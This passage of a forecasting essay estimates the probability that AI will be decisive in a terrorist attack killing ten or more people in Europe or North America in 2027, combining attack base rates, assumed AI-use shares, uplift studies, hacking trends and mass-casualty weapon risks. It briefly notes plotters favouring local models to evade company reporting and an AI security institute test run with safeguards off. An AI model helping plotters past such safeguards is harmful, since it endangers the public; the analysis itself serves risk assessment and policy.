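2. Will AI prove decisive in a terrorist attack there that kills ten or more people?

A plot involves AI if police, prosecutors or a court say publicly that a plotter used it to prepare. AI is decisive if, without it, the attack would not have happened or would have killed fewer than ten people, not counting the attackers. North America means the United States and Canada, and Europe excludes Russia, Ukraine and Turkey. Including Russia would add one of the decade's worst attacks to the base rate, because gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near Moscow in March 2024.

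### Will a new plot involve AI?

The eleven plots that ICCT counted in about 22 months come to six a year.

The Poisson distribution turns an average rate into a probability for each possible count. To see how it works, divide 2027 into days. At six plots a year, the chance of a new plot on any one day is 6/365, or about 1.6%. The year passes without a plot only if all 365 days do, and the chance of that is (1 − 6/365)³⁶⁵, or 0.24%. With ever smaller slices of time, the figure settles at e⁻⁶, or 0.25%. In general, if a forecaster expects λ plots, then:

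P(*k* plots) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−λ), which for λ = 6 is 99.75%.

The formula assumes that the rate is constant and that one plot doesn't make another more likely. Neither assumption is quite true, since more people use AI every month and attackers copy each other, but this hardly changes the answer. With only eleven cases, the true rate could plausibly be as low as three a year, and the chance of at least one plot would still be 95%.

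This result doesn't measure uplift, because the calculation doesn't include what the chatbot told anyone or whether the advice worked. If every answer had been useless, the result would still be 99.75%. A forecaster would get a similar figure for plots involving a smartphone. Broekaert and Clarke call it "almost certain" that more attackers inspired by the Islamic State will ask chatbots for advice. They are very probably right, but their forecast is also about use rather than uplift.

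The Poisson formula is more helpful for spotting a change. If the rate stayed at six plots a year, there would be only about a 4% chance of eleven or more in 2027, so a count that high would suggest the rate had risen. The cause could still be wider use of AI in general.

### How often attacks kill ten or more

By one count, terrorists carried out eleven attacks on this scale in the region from 2016 to 2025.

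| Main weapon | Attacks | Victims killed |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Nice and Berlin (2016), Barcelona (2017), Toronto (2018), New Orleans (2025) | About 140 |
| Guns | Orlando (2016), Pittsburgh (2018), El Paso (2019), Buffalo (2022) | 93 |
| Explosives | Brussels (2016), Manchester (2017) | 54 |

Some of these choices are debatable. The Toronto driver was convicted of murder, not terrorism. The count leaves out the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, because investigators never found a clear motive, and the 2020 Hanau shooting, in which the gunman killed nine people and then his mother. Different choices would give a total between ten and thirteen.

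The choice of years matters more. Eleven attacks in ten years is 1.1 a year, but only two of them came in the last five years, which is 0.4 a year. START InSight (2026) reports that jihadist attacks in Europe have fallen back to their level before the rise of the Islamic State, which favours using the more recent rate.

However, two attacks in five years are too few to establish a rate, and jihadists carried out only seven of the eleven. Some of the recent calm may depend on police work that governments could cut back. *Global Terrorism Threat Assessment 2026* (Byman and Margolis, 2026) notes that the United States is reducing its investment in counterterrorism. A middle figure of 0.7 a year seems reasonable.

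Annual death tolls are a poor guide to the trend. AAP's *Global terrorism falls to a decade low but Western fatalities surge* reports 57 deaths from terrorism in Western countries in 2025, a rise of 280%. That implies only 15 deaths the year before, and the New Orleans attack alone accounted for about a quarter of the 2025 total.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The expected number of attacks in which AI is decisive is:

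attacks that kill ten or more × share whose attackers use AI × share of those in which AI is decisive

The share of attackers who will use AI in 2027 is an assumption. AI is already in everyday use, but some attackers won't trust any online service, and others won't need advice to drive a lorry into a crowd. A range of 30% to 80%, with a central estimate of 50%, covers most plausible values.

The hardest number to choose is the share of attacks in which AI is decisive. As a starting point, Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. If that is right, 0.42 of every 1.42 successes, or about 30%, would not have happened without AI. Bomb-making is the part of this record most like laboratory work, and explosives were the main weapon in two of the eleven attacks, or 18%. Taking 30% of 18% gives about 5%. This estimate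 treats bomb-making like growing cells and assumes that AI adds nothing to attacks with guns and vehicles, so it is little more than an informed guess.

The New Orleans attack shows why the figure should be low. Broekaert and Clarke describe how the attacker scouted the French Quarter with smart glasses and rented an electric truck through a peer-to-peer service. He used new technology to prepare, but he killed people by driving the truck into them.

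| Assumption or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that kill ten or more, per year | 0.4 (2021–2025) | 0.7 (judgment) | 1.1 (2016–2025) |
| Share whose attackers use AI (assumed) | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| Share of those in which AI is decisive (assumed) | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| Expected number in 2027 | 0.0012 | 0.0175 | 0.132 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.1% | 1.7% | 12% |

The high result is about 100 times the low one, mostly because of the third assumption, the decisive share. Varying only the base rate, or only the share who use AI, moves the middle result between 1.0% and about 2.8%. Varying only the decisive share moves it between 0.35% and 5.1%. Research on whether chatbots help plotters succeed would therefore improve the forecast much more than a better count of plots.

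A forecaster who needs one number should use a weighted average of the three cases rather than the middle column, because the high case raises the average more than the low case lowers it. Giving the middle case a weight of 80% and the other two 10% each produces 2.6%. These weights are also assumptions, and moving 10 percentage points from the middle case to the high case would raise the result to 3.7%.

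### Updating on the signals

Lone attackers in the West have propaganda and manuals, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 in the earlier cases, but they don't have a dedicated unit. After the adjustment for small numbers, units appeared before 57% of real gains and 33% of false alarms, so they were missing before 43% of real gains and 67% of false alarms. The likelihood ratio for a missing unit is therefore 0.43/0.67, or 0.64.

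Multiplying 1.6 by 0.64 gives about 1, so the estimate barely changes. If the forecaster also counts the lack of a buying network, with a ratio of 0.73, the estimate falls from 2.6% to 2.0%. But the two signals overlap, so counting both would overstate the evidence.

A deeper problem is that these ratios come from cases about whether a technology *ever* gave terrorists a real gain, while this forecast is about whether AI will be decisive in one very deadly attack in a particular year. It is therefore sensible to leave the estimate at 2.6%.

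### How AI differs from manuals, encryption and drones

A chatbot can answer follow-up questions, as the remote coaches did and *Inspire* could not. Rueben Dass, a researcher quoted by DW, thinks lone actors have to some extent turned to AI for the support that coaches used to give. A chatbot may also be safer for a plotter than a coach, because using one doesn't require contacting another terrorist. Broekaert and Clarke cite Jacob Shapiro's book *The Terrorists' Dilemma*, which argues that terrorists need to communicate to plan well, but that every message gives the authorities something to intercept.

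The coaches' record is the best reply to this argument. They brought more people into plots, but those plots killed few victims. Subrahmanian also points out that untrained attackers often fail because of stress, inexperience or poor logistics, which advice can't remove. He cites an Indian charge sheet from May 2026, which reportedly alleges that a man accused over the Delhi bombing used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. The fatal bomb was in a car, so it is unclear whether that advice contributed to the deaths. The volunteers in the laboratory trial could also ask their chatbots follow-up questions, so the 1.42 figure already includes this advantage and the forecast needs no further adjustment for it.

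Unlike a manual, AI also improves within months. Since the trial, it has moved towards systems that remember earlier conversations and carry out long tasks with little supervision. But better advice doesn't improve anyone's manual skill, and forecasters have already overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI's help. Increasing the decisive share by half seems fair, which is roughly the effect of raising the multiplier for a typical task from 1.42 to 1.8.

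Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Subrahmanian counted 368,944 text-generation models on the popular website Hugging Face in May 2026. Many are versions of the same few originals, so the total overstates the variety, but a plotter needs only one. Broekaert and Clarke found an Islamic State supporter recommending models that run on a user's own computer, because "you can ask it anything" without a company reporting you.

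Manuals, like downloadable models, were impossible to recall, and most of their readers never built anything. Downloadable models are weaker than the best hosted ones. But the best open models are only some months behind, so a company's refusals protect the public from a new capability only for a limited time. This matters more for forecasts about 2029 than for forecasts about 2027, for which an increase of a tenth is enough.

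The companies that host chatbots can refuse requests, keep records and report users, which the publishers of *Inspire* had no wish to do. Even ordinary internet searches can expose a plot. In September 2025 two young men in Belgium tried to make explosives to attack a prominent public figure, and their searches led to their detection, according to Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). A conversation with a chatbot would usually reveal more about someone's intentions than a list of searches. In April 2026 the start-up Throughline announced a service for OpenAI to support users who showed signs of radicalisation.

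Records are useful only if someone can find the right ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning attacks, and that its software flags 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 10,090 people, of whom only 90, fewer than one in a hundred, would be plotters. Reporting everyone flagged would swamp the police and expose thousands of innocent people to investigation, but reporting only the clearest cases would miss some plotters, as OpenAI did before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Still, the laboratory trial ran with safety filters off and no risk of arrest, so its results exaggerate what a real plotter would get from a hosted service. This justifies reducing the estimate by a fifth.

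The combined adjustment is 1.5 × 1.1 × 0.8, or about 1.3, which raises the estimate from 2.6% to 3.4%. All three are judgments, and someone who expects AI to improve faster should use a larger first factor.

### What the rise in AI-assisted hacking suggests

If AI helps most where software can do the whole task, harm from hacking should rise before harm from bombs or biological weapons, as it did in late 2026. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. In Japan, Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) put the number of reported breaches by unauthorised access at 830 in the first 16 days of October, about eight times the spring rate of under 200 a month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve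 AI.

Hacking suits AI because AI can do the work as well as give advice. An AI agent can write a program, run it, see immediately that it failed and try again at little cost. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind. That is a serious gain for someone who can try thousands of targets. Someone building a bomb can't test it thousands of times, and one mistake may kill him.

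The comparison is imperfect, though, because many more people want to steal money or data than want to commit mass murder. A tool that helped both groups equally would produce a visible rise in hacking first. Victims also report breaches in large numbers, while attacks that kill ten or more people are so rare that a doubling could go unnoticed for years. The rise in hacking therefore supports the idea that gains come first in tasks that software can do entirely, but part of the difference may reflect how many people are attempting each crime.

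A quiet period shouldn't be too reassuring, since this rise began nearly four years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Models can also improve quickly. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network had done so only eight months earlier, in April. The December test had no active defenders, the safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access, so a real network might have held out longer.

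Terrorists could now rent or download much of this ability. But killing ten people by computer would also require a physical failure, such as hospital equipment breaking down, that lasted until people died. Adding 0.2 percentage points for this route seems enough.

### Lone attackers

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) attributes 93% of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the last five years to lone actors and finds that they are three times as likely as groups to carry out an attack successfully. One likely reason is that they have no accomplice who might be an informant. A chatbot lets them get advice without losing that advantage.

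But lone attackers' usual methods leave AI little to improve. Europol lists 12 attacks that lone actors completed in the EU in 2025, nine with a blade and one each with a gun, a vehicle and a homemade incendiary device. Suppose that in 2027 there are 12 more such attacks in the EU and 12 in Britain and North America combined, half of the attackers use AI, and it gives a real gain in 2% of those cases. The expected number of real gains is then 24 × 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.24, so the chance of at least one is about 21%. The chatbot would probably have strengthened the attacker's resolve or corrected a mistake, and most likely few people would die.

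Teenagers are the group to watch, because so few of their plots go ahead now that a small improvement in secrecy would sharply increase their attacks. Between 2022 and 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace, the authorities foiled 97% of plots that involved a minor, compared with 68% of those that involved only adults. If better advice on secrecy cut the 97% to 94%, twice as many plots involving minors would go ahead. The same three-percentage-point drop for adult-only plots would increase attacks by only about a tenth.

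### Organised groups

Boko Haram's AI units make a real gain more likely for groups in war zones. Five of the twelve comparable claims about earlier technologies involved real gains, so a crude base rate is 42%. Multiplying the odds by 1.7, the ratio for dedicated units, raises this to 55%. The reports of training and combat use shouldn't raise the estimate further, because they rest on the same interviews as the evidence for the units. The base rate may be too high, since it comes from famous alarms.

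A fair estimate is therefore about a 50% chance that AI will have given at least one organised group a real gain by the end of 2027. The chance that public evidence will show it by then is much lower, perhaps 15%, because somebody would have to compare similar attacks with and without AI. The gain would most likely be in repairing weapons or adapting drones. Broekaert and Clarke expect Islamic State branches in Somalia, the Sahel and Afghanistan to borrow some techniques from Ukraine, possibly including AI-assisted navigation where jamming blocks satellite signals. They add that simple exploding drones may suit terrorists better.

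A gain in Nigeria would barely change the forecast for Europe and North America, because plotters there lack workshops and military explosives, and better software doesn't supply them.

### Mass-casualty weapons

Terrorists have not killed ten or more people with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in the region since at least 2001. Zero attacks in 25 years doesn't mean zero risk, so a common convention is to count half an event, which gives 0.5/25, or 2% a year. Anyone attempting such an attack in 2027 would probably use AI. If 80% of successful attacks involve AI, and AI is decisive in 15% of those cases, the chance of a successful attack that year in which AI is decisive is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.15, or 0.24%, about one in 400.

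This estimate is weaker than the one for ordinary attacks because it rests on an absence of cases. If the forecaster counted a quarter of an event instead of half, the estimate would halve, and the data couldn't show which count was right. The estimate also covers any attack that kills ten or more people, and an epidemic would be far less likely than such an attack.

Adding 0.2 percentage points for hacking and 0.24 for mass-casualty weapons to the earlier 3.4% gives 3.8%, or about 4%. This is the chance that AI will be decisive, but a yes also requires evidence that it was. Investigators may never recover the attacker's conversations with the AI, or may not be able to tell what he would have done without them. If the evidence shows that AI was decisive in half of such cases, the chance of a yes is about 2%.

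### Rare attacks with very high death tolls

Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst possible attacks more severe but makes likely attacks only moderately worse. They use "gray swans" for extreme attacks that can be foreseen, such as a chemical or biological attack designed with AI, or a swarm of dozens or hundreds of partly autonomous drones. A "black swan" is an event that nobody's model included, so it can't appear in a forecast. They recommend preparing for black swans through resilience and tests based on imagined, unlikely attacks.

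Juelich sounds more alarmed, calling terrorists' adoption of AI a present and growing threat, according to HSToday. Her interviews suggest analysts have underestimated it. Boko Haram's use of AI remains conventional, but some former members told her the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons. The Decoder quotes her conclusion that this is a warning to take seriously the pursuit of chemical and biological weapons with AI.

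The two positions are closer than they sound. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Juelich's study limits any current uplift to planning and troubleshooting, which is similar to Broekaert and Clarke's view of the more likely attacks. Both sides also think the worst cases deserve attention. They disagree about how much weight to give a group's enthusiasm. Considering a weapon counts only as interest, the first of the five levels of outcome, and terrorists have been interested in many weapons they never built. But Boko Haram also has territory, money and people assigned to AI, so its interest is more worrying than a lone teenager's.

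Subrahmanian argues that such groups may show restraint because even very violent organisations have supporters, whom an epidemic could kill along with everyone else. He worries more about cults and nihilists who want society to collapse. The nihilists are often isolated individuals or loose online networks with no laboratory or staff. Aum Shinrikyo is frightening because it had scientists and money as well as the wish for mass death, a combination that has been rare. AI would increase the danger most if it let someone with that motive act without an organisation.

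Precautions against a very deadly attack can be worthwhile even if the attack is very unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI creates a one in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. A 4% chance each year of an attack that kills 20 people has an expected toll of 0.8 deaths a year. Measured by expected deaths, the less likely attack matters more than ten times as much, even though it probably won't happen within a person's lifetime.

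The same reasoning also limits spending. Without a limit, anyone could justify any measure by imagining a large enough disaster. A precaution that removed a tenth of the larger risk would save one expected life a year, so it would be worth about what governments pay to save a life elsewhere, which is more than $10 million in the United States. If the true chance of an attack were one in a million, the precaution would be worth a hundredth of that, and a forecaster cannot tell from the historical record which chance is right.

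The best precautions are therefore useful even if the feared attack never comes. Quick detection of outbreaks, for example, also helps against natural diseases and laboratory accidents. Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge before its release costs little compared with training it, and is more useful for a downloadable model because the company can't take it back. Mass surveillance of chatbot users is harder to defend because it would certainly reduce the privacy of millions of people, and those most determined to hide could switch to models on their own computers.

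### What should raise or lower the estimate

In March, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) rightly asked GAO what is known about how AI has changed extremists' ability to conduct terrorist activities. GAO's chatbot tests in November answered only a small part of that question. The observations below would help answer more of it. The ratios are judgments, and each new estimate starts from a 4% chance that, in a given year, AI will be decisive in an attack that kills ten or more people.

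| Observation | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A court record shows that a plotter's bomb worked only after a chatbot corrected a fault | 2.5 | 9% |
| A larger laboratory trial with current models finds that AI at least doubles completed work | 2 | 8% |
| Terrorists use AI to shut down a hospital or a power supply | 1.5 | 6% |
| Records from Boko Haram's AI units show clearly better results in comparable attacks | 1.2 | 5% |
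| The number of known AI plots doubles, in line with AI use among people of the same age | 1 | 4% |
| Two more years bring many AI-assisted plots but no real gain | 0.7 | 3% |
| A larger trial has plenty of successes and still finds no benefit from AI | 0.6 | 2.4% |
| Plotters who used AI get no further than similar plotters who didn't | 0.5 | 2% |

The Boko Haram records would change the estimate for organised groups much more. A ratio of 4 for that question would raise it from 50% to 80%.

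A forecaster shouldn't multiply all these ratios together. A new model that doubled success in the laboratory would probably also correct more of plotters' mistakes, and in that case it is safer to apply only the larger ratio.

The estimate can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2016 and 2017 the region averaged three attacks a year that killed ten or more people. If attacks returned to that level and AI were no more helpful than before, the estimate would rise from 4% to about 16%, because there would be more attacks for AI to influence. The estimate would also rise, to about 6%, if the authorities foiled 50% of adult plots instead of 68%, because about 1.6 times as many would go ahead.
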